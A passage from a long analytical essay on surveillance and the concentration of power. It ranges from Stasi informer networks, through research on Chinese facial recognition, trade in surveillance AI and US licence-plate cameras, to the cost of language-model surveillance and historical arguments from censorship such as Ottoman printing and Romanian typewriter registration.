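The Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff and 173,000 informers when it collapsed, which Bruce puts at about one in fifty East Germans aged 18 to 80. The BStU, the German agency that took charge of the Stasi's files, gives a figure of 189,000 informers, which includes people who worked for foreign intelligence, according to a breakdown in the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had about 7,000 staff before the war for a population more than three times as large, so the Stasi had roughly forty times as many full-time staff per head.

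These totals overstate how many people were spying. The staff included typists and night watchmen, and Bruce estimates that almost 40% of the informers did not spy in the usual sense. Some lent the Stasi their homes for secret meetings, and others were known supporters of the regime who reported only in general terms.

In the rural district of Perleberg, 24 of the 53 full-time staff in 1989 worked directly on surveillance. They ran about 624 informers, one for every 76 people of working age. In 1987 they held 2,787 meetings with informers and received more than 5,000 written reports, about one for every nine people of working age. Officers earned promotion and bonuses partly by recruiting informers and meeting them often, which rewarded quantity over quality.

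Much of the Stasi's work led nowhere. In the late 1950s, a 70-year-old man told the Stasi that his cleaning lady was a Western spy, and officers investigated for a year before they established that she had only turned down his advances. The Stasi also continued to rely on ordinary denunciations. In 1955, after it had doubled its informer network in two years, between 30% and 50% of its major operations still began with an anonymous tip.

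### Damage that outlasted the state

Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places cannot show whether Stasi surveillance changed how people behaved, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already distrustful or poor. Lichter and colleagues got around this problem by using differences between the Stasi's district offices. East Germany was extremely centralised, and its districts, which the government had drawn up rather haphazardly in 1952, had no power to make laws. But each district's Stasi office decided for itself how to watch its territory, and some recruited far more informers than others.

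Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. To exclude anything peculiar to a county itself, they used only the part of the difference in informers that they could predict from the rest of each county's district. They followed people in a long-running household survey until 2010, classifying them by where they lived in 1989 even if they later moved. Counties averaged 38 informers per 10,000 inhabitants, and a typical difference between counties (one standard deviation) was 14 per 10,000.

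An increase of that size reduced trust in strangers by about a tenth of a standard deviation and made people 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote. It also reduced their interest and involvement in politics. Income fell by 84 euros a month, about as much as it would with 0.6 fewer years of schooling, and people spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. The loss of trust appeared before the economic losses, which suggests it may have helped cause them.

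The main threat to these results is that something else may have changed at the district borders. Lichter and colleagues found no sign of this in the counties' industries or population. The number of informers also did not match differences in voting, religion or unemployment from the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed. But the estimates are larger under the border design than in a plain comparison of all counties, so they depend a good deal on the assumption that the study missed nothing relevant.

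The study also compares more surveillance with less, so it cannot measure the total effect of having a Stasi. And it concerns informers, who were colleagues, neighbours and friends. Surveillance by software might leave people's trust in one another intact while still making them afraid of the state. The finding about politics matters most for the concentration of power, because people who neither trust strangers nor take part in public life find it hard to organise against a government. This weakness persisted for up to twenty years after the government that caused it had gone.

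### Why the Stasi did not prevent 1989

The Stasi knew who its organised opponents were. In a June 1989 report, it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members. That autumn tens of thousands of people left East Germany through Hungary, and on 9 October about 70,000 marched in Leipzig while the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Citizens began to occupy Stasi offices in December. The BStU finds this all the more remarkable because the Stasi had seemed omnipresent and all-powerful. On 15 January 1990 demonstrators entered its headquarters in Berlin.

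Enforcement failed first in East Germany, and no amount of surveillance files could make up for that. Soviet tanks had put down an uprising there in 1953, but Mikhail Gorbachev would not send them again, and the East German leaders were unwilling to order a massacre themselves.

Self-censorship had also deprived the rulers of a warning. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that people who fear the police hide their opinions, so nobody can tell how many would join a protest if it looked safe. In a hypothetical town of ten people, Anna will protest alone, Ben will join once he sees one protester, Clara once she sees two, and so on, until all ten are in the street. If Ben waits for two protesters instead of one, Anna protests alone and the town looks loyal. A government that reads private messages might learn more about people like Ben, at least until they hide their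 views there too.

### Ten million people for $5,000 a day

The Stasi's shortage of readers is the part of this history that AI changes most. Suppose a government wants a language model to read everything that ten million people write or say on the phone. Such models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each person produces 5,000 tokens a day, about 3,750 English words, the total is:

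10,000,000 × 5,000 = 50 billion tokens a day

At $0.10 per million tokens, the daily bill is:

50,000 × $0.10 = $5,000

That is $1.8 million a year, or a twentieth of a cent per person per day. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours straight would get through 120,000 words, so the same job would take about 310,000 people. That is more than three times the Stasi's full-time staff, for a population well below East Germany's 16 million.

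The price is realistic for small models. In 2025 Google charged $0.10 per million tokens of input for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and OpenAI charged $0.05 for GPT-5 nano. The cost of a given level of ability has fallen further since. Models of this size can sort messages by topic or tone, though they miss irony and allusion more often than larger ones do. Anthropic charged $5 per million for Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model in late 2025, which would bring the bill to $250,000 a day. A government could cut that to $7,500 by screening every message with Flash-Lite and using Opus to check only the most suspicious 1%.

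These sums cover only reading, but the model's answers add little. At $0.40 per million output tokens, a 50-token verdict on each person would cost $200 a day in total. A remark that seems harmless today may look different beside last month's messages, but giving the model that context costs far more. Rereading everyone's messages from the past year every day would raise the bill at the low price to about $1.8 million a day, although keeping a running summary of each person would be much cheaper.

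The largest omissions are the other steps in surveillance. Someone must obtain the messages (which end-to-end encryption can prevent), transcribe speech, and match accounts to people. Conversations in a kitchen or on a walk aren't captured unless a microphone is nearby.

When the price of analysis falls, whoever already holds the data gains the most, and that is usually a state or a very large company. A tool this cheap should favour the weak by Orwell's test, but although a newspaper or a campaign group can also afford $5,000, neither has the 50 billion tokens to analyse.

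### A hundred false alarms for every target

Automated surveillance also makes many mistakes. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a target, such as an organiser of illegal protests, and the system correctly classifies 99% of both targets and non-targets. In a population of ten million, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 targets. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,999,000 people, or 99,990, so only about one in a hundred of the people flagged would be a target.

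If an officer needs a day to check each flag, a force of 1,000 officers will need about five months to check them all, and the system will keep raising new flags in the meantime. An ordinary police force could not keep up, and it would spend most of its time clearing innocent people.

The result depends heavily on how rare the targets are. If the government is looking for anyone who dislikes it, and that is one person in ten, the same system performs very differently:

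| Targets in the population | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 990,000 | 90,000 | 92% |

In this case most of the flags are correct, but there are more than a million of them. As in the other case, the limit is human labour, because no government has enough staff to question or arrest so many people at once.

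Governments can ease this limit. Even if 99% of the people on a list are not targets, a person on it is still a hundred times more likely to be one than a person picked at random, and officers can begin with the highest-scoring names. A second test that was also 99% accurate, and whose errors were independent of the first's, would cut the list to about 980 targets and 1,000 others. In practice, a second model that reads the same messages will often repeat the first one's errors, so the second test needs different evidence, such as location records.

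A harsher option is to punish suspects without checking whether they are guilty. A democratic police force that arrests a hundred innocent people for each guilty one will face lawsuits and angry voters, but a dictatorship may accept the errors, or even find the general fear useful. It can also impose penalties that need no officer, such as blocking a bank card or refusing a train ticket. Indiscriminate punishment also harms rulers, because people have less reason to obey if they expect to suffer either way.

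More data does not guarantee more useful leads either. From 2015 to 2019 the US National Security Agency spent about $100 million on a programme that collected Americans' call records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2020 that the programme had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have, and that one of those cases led to an investigation.

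### China's human informers

In *The Sentinel State*, the political scientist Minxin Pei (2023) describes China's surveillance as above all labour-intensive, although China is the country people most often cite as proof that machines can now do the watching. His evidence comes largely from yearbooks in which Chinese counties report on their own work and sometimes disclose how many informers they have and how many people they watch.

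In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that between 0.7% and 1.1% of China's population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, serve as general informers, mostly without pay. The police also have more specialised informers. He estimates that two mass surveillance programmes keep between 7.3 and 12.7 million people on watch lists. Local officials and informers do most of the checking on where these people are. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the annual session of parliament, a local authority may assign five people to a single target.

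According to Pei, China has improved how surveillance is organised. At the Stasi's ratio of staff to population, China would need about 8.5 million secret police, but its entire uniformed force is about 2 million. It manages with fewer because it spreads the work among universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned firms, and because Communist Party committees at every level of government coordinate them. No country in the Soviet bloc had similar committees. Pei therefore expects governments that buy Chinese cameras to get less from them than China does, because they lack the party's organisation.

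Pei accepts that technology has greatly increased what the party can see, but he stresses its limits. A person can put on a mask or leave their phone at home. Cameras need constant cleaning, and indebted local governments pay for most of the system. He also thinks the system works well only because so few people are on the lists, and that it could be overwhelmed if another 1% of the population, about 14 million people, turned to protest.

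The estimates are rough, since they extrapolate from whichever counties disclosed figures. Pei also concedes that outsiders know little about how the technology works, because procurement records show what the police bought but the technical details are secret. His evidence is therefore much better for the human part of the system than for the technology, which he considers less important. It also largely predates cheap language models, which could take over much of the reading and reporting. They could not physically guard a dissident's home, so Pei's argument holds best for enforcement, unless machines eventually replace the officers as well.

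### Watching from below

Some writers doubt that surveillance has to favour the centre. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and novelist David Brin asked readers to imagine two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought that cameras would spread whatever the law said, and that privacy laws would restrain ordinary people more than the powerful, who would go on watching in secret. He concluded that citizens should insist on being able to watch the powerful in return.

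Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who has worn cameras since the 1980s, calls this "sousveillance", from the French for watching from below. In a 2003 paper, he, Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman described openly filming the staff of shops that filmed their customers. Employees often objected.

The filming of police officers is the most important real example. In May 2020 a seventeen-year-old, Darnella Frazier, filmed the Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police had first announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". Her video made that account impossible to defend, and a jury convicted Chauvin of murder in 2021. In 2014 a bystander had filmed a New York officer with his arm around Eric Garner's neck. That video was also clear, and millions of people saw it too, but a grand jury declined to indict the officer, and the city took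 five years to dismiss him.

Citizens with phones can now collect evidence, identify an officer from a badge number and, with AI, search thousands of hours of footage, but they cannot arrest anyone. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to Brin in 2008 that if a police officer demands your identity card, a right to see the officer's card in return does not make the two of you equal, because only the officer can detain you. Brin replied that the powerful will always be able to see everyone else, so the right to watch them in return is the only protection that has ever worked.

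Schneier is right about the imbalance, but Brin's position can still hold where someone else is able to act on a recording. Frazier could not punish Chauvin, but prosecutors, a jury and a free press could. In a country where the police control the prosecutors, juries and press, the same video would mainly endanger the person who filmed it.

Who holds the recording also matters. In a trial of more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, DC, randomly assigned body cameras had no detectable effect on officers' use of force or on complaints against them (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019). The police kept the footage, so the trial tested surveillance controlled by the institution being watched. It may also have found little because bystanders with phones were already filming officers with and without body cameras.

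Since 1992, when the Stasi no longer existed, East Germans have been able to request the files it had kept on them. Lichter and colleagues found more requests per head in districts that had had more informers. The protesters of 1989 gained this access by overthrowing the government, which they did without seeing its files.

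## What has AI surveillance been shown to do?

The East Germans who marched in 1989 faced a secret police that collected far more information than it could analyse. Since at least 2013, China's police have been buying facial recognition software. Researchers can compare records of those purchases with news reports of unrest to test whether this kind of AI makes protest rarer.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

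The most thorough test is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which uses 9,267 cases of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports. About a quarter of these cases were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to organise a boycott. The study also searched 2,997,105 Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition firms. In one of these contracts, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

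Unrest led security agencies to buy more facial recognition. When a prefecture (the level of government between province and county) had about 18 more unrest events, or one standard deviation, its agencies signed about 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter, or 0.20 standard deviations, against an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest and fell back later, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

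A local slump could cause both unrest and new police spending, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the test using the weather. Storms affect whether people gather and are not affected by police budgets. The researchers used a statistical procedure to search 18 weather measures for combinations that predicted where unrest would occur on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Thunder was among the best predictors. Unrest explained by the weather had an estimated effect on purchases of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 in the simpler test. But the higher figures come from a single random split of the data. The median across 100 different splits was 0.24, so the simpler estimate may be closer to the truth.

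Comparing unrest across prefectures would not show whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how much unrest rose in each prefecture when the weather favoured it. In a prefecture with an average stock of facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather increased unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation larger, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought cameras as well as software, but cameras alone made no detectable difference.

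The reduction of a quarter is a rough estimate, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to about half. A more serious problem is that purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, did not vary by chance. A prefecture that bought a lot of it may also have had a more capable government or a harsher police chief, and either could have prevented unrest without the software.

Beraja and colleagues checked several such explanations. AI that hospitals, schools and public banks bought did not clearly reduce unrest, so it is unlikely that prefectures keen on technology are simply calmer. The result also held when they accounted for past police hiring. These checks could still have missed a local crackdown that coincided with the purchases.

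Gaps in news coverage could also bias the results. If well-equipped police also keep protests out of the news, the software will seem to have prevented unrest that the police only hid. But the reduction was similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja says the results suggest that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence that police buy facial recognition after unrest is considerably stronger than the evidence that it prevents further unrest.

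### Effects on the police and the industry

Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. The software seems to have replaced some of the officers who watch the streets and created work for others who act on its results. This is consistent with Pei's account of Chinese surveillance as labour-intensive, because he mostly counts unpaid informers and neighbourhood officials, who are not included in police hiring figures. Together, the two findings suggest that a state can reduce one kind of surveillance labour while still depending on another.

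The purchases also helped the firms that made the software. Beraja and colleagues followed firms whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture that had just had above-average unrest. Two years later, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. This is probably because the contracts gave firms money and access to government data, including surveillance video, both of which are useful for other products.

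The output of these firms had not been rising unusually fast before the contract, which makes it less likely that they were about to grow anyway. They also outperformed firms whose first contract came from another public body in a place with similar unrest, by almost ten products in the basic comparison. When Beraja and colleagues allowed for the size of the firm and the contract, that gap shrank to about four products and was no longer statistically significant. The firms with security contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, in an industry where very few firms export.

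Together, these results describe a loop: unrest leads to purchases, purchases improve the technology, and better technology makes unrest less likely. Orwell's rule leaves out this way for AI to centralise power, because the loop depends on who pays for development rather than on the finished product's price. The loop does not need an autocracy, though. Beraja and colleagues compare it to the American military's funding of the research behind the internet, which had huge commercial benefits and did not make the United States a dictatorship.

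They think that AI provides one part of the Chinese state's power to coerce, and that repression is one of several reasons for the growth of China's AI industry. They do not think that AI is the main reason for the country's political stability, at least so far, or that repression is the main reason for the industry's success.

### How surveillance affects people who never protest

A government that can identify its opponents may also spend less on everyone else. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, assumes that a dictator has two main ways to prevent protests. He can arrest the people likely to lead them, or he can spend money on things nearly everyone values, such as pensions and hospitals, so that moderate citizens stay at home. To arrest the right people, he needs information that frightened citizens hide. Surveillance provides that information, so Xu predicts that it leads to more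 arrests and less spending on the general public.

Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a national police system that the government built in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If someone on a police blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted his local police, who sent officers to stop him. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005 and the other 280 or so had not, so Xu could compare how their counties' spending changed over the next two years.

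Security spending grew 3.6% to 11.6% more in counties with the finished system than elsewhere, depending on the method. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in those counties. The combined shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so shifting money within a fixed budget cannot fully explain it. Prefectures that finished early may have differed from others in ways Xu could not measure, but before 2005 security spending in their counties had followed much the same path as elsewhere.

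In the second stage, the government installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a US congressional commission's list, which surely misses many cases. Counties with the cameras detained about 0.1 more people a year than the others, against an average of 0.13. This is a large proportional increase, but it amounts to only roughly one more known prisoner per county every ten years. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents or that people may have learned to hide.

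If Xu is right, surveillance reduces the power even of people the police never bother. A government that cannot tell who might lead a revolt has to keep millions of people reasonably content, which gives them some influence even without a vote. Once it can identify potential leaders, it has less need to please everyone else. But Xu's evidence is mostly about databases and ordinary cameras. The police added facial recognition only later, so he measured an effect of digital surveillance in general, and AI may have added to it.

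### Which countries buy it

If facial recognition centralised power wherever it was adopted, countries that imported it should tend to become less democratic. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2025 working paper by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, counts 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Sellers in China made 250 of these deals and sellers in the United States made 215. Some buyers were companies rather than governments.

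Among the hundred largest economies, strong democracies bought more than twice as much as everyone else:

| Average number of deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Sellers in China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Sellers in the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Much of the difference in the totals is probably due to wealth, since a typical strong democracy in the data has an economy about three times as large. Beraja and colleagues allowed for this and found that autocracies and weak democracies favoured surveillance AI relative to other advanced technologies, such as robotics. They also found that, compared with its sales of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy. American exports did not show this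 pattern.

The timing of the purchases suggests a political motive. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher than usual, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. Strong democracies did not buy more in such years. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest, but not more of other advanced technologies.

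Election quality also declined in the countries that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, according to an index that includes media bias and whether the opposition can run. Of the 21 countries with above-median purchases, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 with smaller purchases. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that the AI caused the decline, since the purchases and the damage to elections may be "joint outcomes" of a government's decision to tighten its control. The weapons purchases support this interpretation, as does a similar but less certain pattern for AI from the United States.

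The results for strong democracies count against the idea that surveillance AI inherently centralises power. These countries made more deals in total, and their elections showed no consistent decline when they bought Chinese systems during unrest. In Winner's terms, this is evidence that the technology does not require centralised power, though it may still be "strongly compatible" with it, because the governments that most wanted control were especially keen to have the technology. In a newspaper commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) describe facial recognition as a dual-use technology that can benefit consumers and firms, and call for rules to keep its spread from helping autocrats.

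These findings offer only limited reassurance about democracies. The estimates for them come from only 45 countries and range from a small decline to a larger improvement, depending on which factors the calculation accounts for. The index measures elections, so it could miss a large increase in police power over immigrants or protesters in a country whose elections stayed fair.

### Similar systems under different governments

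Case studies can show changes in policing that an election index misses. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six AI systems from the first idea to everyday use, drawing on audits, leaked screenshots, procurement notices and investigative journalism. They found that similar features help authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected the features to differ.

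| System | Stated purpose | How it worked in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (Xinjiang, China) | Security | Combined medical, location and phone data on Uyghurs; fixed rules picked people to detain |
| Sfera (Moscow) | Paying metro fares by face | Police used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests |
| Lavender (Gaza) | Identifying militants for the Israeli military | Had an error rate of about 10%; analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
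| Facial recognition vans (United Kingdom) | Finding suspects | Police had wide discretion over when to use them |
| Flock Safety (United States) | Fighting crime by tracking number plates | Officers gave vague reasons for searches, so audits achieved little |
| SlimmeCheck (Amsterdam) | Detecting welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often in tests |

Several of these systems became more powerful when officials connected them to data that other bodies had collected for other purposes. In Moscow, for example, a convenient way to pay for the metro also gave police a way to find protesters. Some past demonstrators reported that police arrested them before public holidays, when no protest had yet taken place.

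The systems also did not need very capable AI. In Xinjiang, advanced cameras fed data to a platform that selected people for detention using simple "if this, then that" rules. Sania and colleagues conclude that authoritarian uses of AI are already a problem, however capable frontier models turn out to be. They also argue that these uses result from decisions by developers, buyers and users, and so are not inevitable.

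Sania and colleagues' finding that regime type is not decisive should be read with some care. A poorly kept search log in an American police department and a missing check in Xinjiang may count as the same kind of weakness, but their consequences are very different. The study also picked systems that already fitted a category of AI-enabled authoritarianism, and left the features that restrain such systems for later work. Six systems chosen this way can show that surveillance goes wrong in democracies too, but not how often it does or how much courts and voters help.

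What happened to the six systems suggests that these restraints matter. Amsterdam's city government dismantled SlimmeCheck after audits for bias, the only confirmed shutdown among the six. Israel's military has reportedly stopped using Lavender, partly because of international pressure. Sania and colleagues describe the other four as still expanding in June 2026, though Flock's was about to lose many customers.

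### Licence-plate cameras in the United States

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and record their number plates. Sania and colleagues report that the company's cameras are in more than 6,000 American cities. The network is formally decentralised, because police departments, businesses and residents' associations sign their own contracts, and private customers own the data their cameras collect. But when customers share data, an officer in one state can look for a car in many others, so thousands of separate local decisions can produce something close to a national tracking system.

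In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local and state police appeared to have searched Flock's network of licence plate readers more than 4,000 times for federal immigration agents or for immigration purposes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the main federal agency for deportations, had no contract with Flock at the time. Some states restrict how their police may share plate data, but Sania and colleagues describe informal sharing arrangements that let federal agencies get around these laws.

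American courts have placed some limits on tracking. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records from a phone company. A federal appeals court relied on that decision in 2021 when it ruled against a Baltimore programme that had photographed most of the city from the air, because the stored images let police reconstruct people's movements. In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed police to use records from four plate readers on two bridges without a warrant, but said it would rule differently on a network with enough cameras in enough places. By this reasoning, a system can become unlawful just by adding cameras.

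The protection has a large gap, because federal agencies have argued that they may buy from data brokers what they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. Phone apps collect location data, advertising companies pass it on, and government agencies can then buy it. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that ICE and two other agencies had used such data without following the department's own privacy rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop these purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

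Local governments have been quicker to act. According to Secure Justice, an Oakland group that campaigns against surveillance, 214 cities and counties had dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 (TechSpot, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, 2026). In October, Chemello reported that the total was still growing fast (*The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts*, 2026). These cities and counties are still a small share of the places where Flock operates.

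Cancelling a contract does not always get rid of the cameras. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Flock kept some in service after communities had cancelled, and that police departments unplugged or removed them when the company ignored their requests. Tempe, Arizona, turned off all 33 of its Flock readers in August 2026 and decided not to replace them, but cities can also switch to other companies that sell similar equipment, as Centers (2026) points out in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*. Widespread cancellations may therefore hurt Flock more than they reduce surveillance.

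Despite these limits, the cancellations are evidence against the idea that surveillance inherently centralises power. Residents objected, elected officials listened, and the police lost a tool that many of them wanted to keep. People in Xinjiang had no comparable way to object. But even in the United States, such resistance takes a lot of work, since people have to repeat the same campaign city by city, while a federal agency needs access to only one search system.

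### Language models

The main datasets are too old to include the AI systems that now worry people most. Xu's data end in 2017, the Chinese study's in 2020 and the trade study's in 2021, all before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The studies therefore measure databases, cameras and facial recognition software, but not models that can read messages and write reports about them.

In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) argues that existing language models have ended the shortage of analysis that limited earlier mass surveillance. Ball, who helped report on Edward Snowden's leaks, recalls that the National Security Agency spent billions of dollars but could show Congress only one clear success from its mass collection, which was finding an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab.

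In Ball's hypothetical scenario, federal agencies buy data to identify anonymous protesters, and AI personas join the protesters' private chat groups to learn where they plan to meet. He bases his argument on interviews with police, intelligence officers and people in the AI industry. He is probably right that the technology exists, given how cheaply models can now read text. But we can't infer from this whether it would prevent protests, how many innocent people it would flag, or how courts would respond.

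In the earlier studies, governments bought facial recognition soon after unrest, and there is little reason to think they would be less interested in software that reads messages. Facial recognition did more when police also had cameras, so language models will probably help governments most when they already have the data. The difference between strong democracies and other countries may well persist, because it seems to come from what governments want and what courts and voters allow.

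The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to language models. Facial recognition helps police identify people in a crowd, but a language model could help them find the organisers before a crowd forms, which might prevent far more protests. Protesters can also use language models to translate, plan and publicise, and they had no similar use for facial recognition. A study of language models would therefore have to measure the effects of use by both police and citizens, whereas a study of facial recognition can mostly ignore citizens' use of it.

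Language models may also be harder for researchers to study than facial recognition. Chinese police bought facial recognition from specialised firms through public contracts, so Beraja and colleagues could tell when and where police acquired it. A police department that runs an open-weight model on computers it already owns may leave no such record. To repeat Xu's comparison, a researcher would need to know when each county's police began using a model on people's messages, which a government has good reason to keep secret.

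## When institutions try to suppress a technology, what does that show about it?

Governments may hide how they use a technology, but they usually restrict technologies in the open, through bans, licences and court cases. Some people therefore judge a technology by how the powerful react to it. If sultans feared the printing press and intelligence agencies fear encryption, they reason, both must give power to ordinary people. Set out in full, this argument from suppression goes:

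1. Powerful institutions want to keep their power.
2. They can usually tell which technologies would reduce it.
3. They therefore try to suppress those technologies, and seldom suppress others.
4. A powerful institution is trying to suppress this technology.
5. So this technology probably takes power from that institution and spreads it to other people.

The converse argument is that institutions embrace whatever strengthens them, so a technology that governments adopt eagerly must centralise power. The Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition after unrest seem to be an example.

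Aaron Ross Powell, a former director of the website Libertarianism.org, comes close to the argument from suppression. He writes that to tax, regulate and punish its citizens, a modern state has to know what they say, earn and buy, and that encryption and decentralised networks deprive it of this knowledge. He expects governments to ban such tools and threaten their makers, but to fail in the end. Powell thus predicts how governments will react from what encryption does. The argument from suppression instead infers what a technology does from how governments react, which works only if they seldom suppress technologies for other reasons.

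### How much a ban should change our minds

Suppose that 100 technologies weaken governments and 100 strengthen them, and that governments restrict 60 of those that weaken them and 30 of those that strengthen them. A technology picked at random has a 50% chance of being one that weakens governments. If we learn that it is restricted, the chance rises to 60 in 90, or 67%.

Now suppose governments restrict 50 of the technologies that strengthen them instead of 30. The chance that a restricted technology weakens them then rises only to 60 in 110, or 55%, so a ban is almost no evidence that it does. Leaving a technology alone also becomes weaker evidence that it strengthens governments. The chance that it does is 64% when they restrict 30 of the technologies that strengthen them, but 56% when they restrict 50.

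Nobody has measured these rates for real governments. People who make the argument usually list banned technologies that helped dissidents, but such a list doesn't show how often governments restrict technologies that strengthen their own power. It also leaves out the many rules on cars, medicines and aircraft that have little to do with anyone's hold on power.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

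The Ottoman Empire is the most famous example of a state that held back printing. Jewish immigrants set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s, but the first officially approved press for Turkish, then written in Arabic script, did not produce a book until 1729.

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) attributes the Ottoman delay in adopting printing to the sultan's dependence on religious scholars. They taught mostly by word of mouth, preached on Fridays in the sultan's name, and helped persuade people that he had a right to collect taxes. Cheap books would have let people learn without the scholars, so printing threatened the sultan's revenue even though it would have made the empire richer.

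In the model behind this explanation, the ruler decides how freely people may use a new technology. He can choose any level *θ* from 1, which is a ban, up to *θ\**, which is complete freedom. Total output is *S* × *θ*, where *S* is what society already produces. His revenue is:

revenue = *b* × *S* × *θ* × e^(*γθ*)

Here *b* reflects the tax rate and how much of the tax he manages to collect, and *γ* is the technology's effect on his legitimacy. If *γ* is negative, people become less willing to pay as the technology spreads, and revenue peaks at *θ* = −1/*γ*. Suppose free printing would double output, so that *θ\** is 2. The ruler's best choice is then:

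- If *γ* is above −0.5, he allows printing without limits.
- If *γ* is between −1 and −0.5, he allows some uses. At −0.8, for example, he stops at *θ* = 1.25, so output rises by a quarter instead of doubling.
- If *γ* is below −1, he bans it.

A ruler may therefore tolerate a technology that weakens him. If *γ* is −0.3, free printing reduces the share of output he can collect by about a quarter, but output doubles, so his revenue still rises by almost half. This is a problem for the converse argument, since a government may accept some loss of control for the wealth a technology brings.

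The model also explains why European and Ottoman rulers treated the printing press differently. According to Coşgel and colleagues, European rulers relied less on the Church for their legitimacy by 1450, and a printer in trouble could move to a neighbouring state. Most European rulers censored particular books rather than banning a whole script. The Ottomans adopted firearms within decades because guns helped them conquer land and collect taxes. This counts against the old theory that they simply disliked new inventions.

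The evidence for an Ottoman ban on printing is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that his son renewed the ban on pain of death. But nobody has produced the edict, and a Turkish critic pointed out in 1916 that the archives held no edicts from before 1553. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), the historian Kathryn Schwartz argues that the surviving sources do not support a ban at all, and that early modern Europeans came up with the idea to explain why Ottomans did not print. Coşgel and colleagues accept the doubts about the edict, but infer a severe restriction from a promise in the permission that the printer İbrahim Müteferrika received in the 1720s, that printing would not "again be hidden".

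After this permission, Ottoman printers produced only 33 books in the rest of the century. The government still barred religious subjects, which might have sold best, but low demand probably mattered a great deal too, since historians put literacy at around 2–3% even in 1800. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that religious scholars also helped to run the presses. They checked proofs and revived the business after Müteferrika's death, and in 1831 one of them became the first director of the state's centralised printing establishment. This makes it hard to believe that the clergy simply opposed the press. It doesn't refute Coşgel and colleagues' account of the earlier delay, because Başaran's evidence mostly comes from after the 1720s, by which time they think the sultan depended less on the scholars.

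### Typewriters and photocopiers

The motive is much clearer in communist Europe. In April 1983 a Romanian decree required citizens to register their typewriters with the police. The decree's stated purpose was to prevent anti-communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. The Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) reports that owners had to register again every year and explain why they needed the machine.

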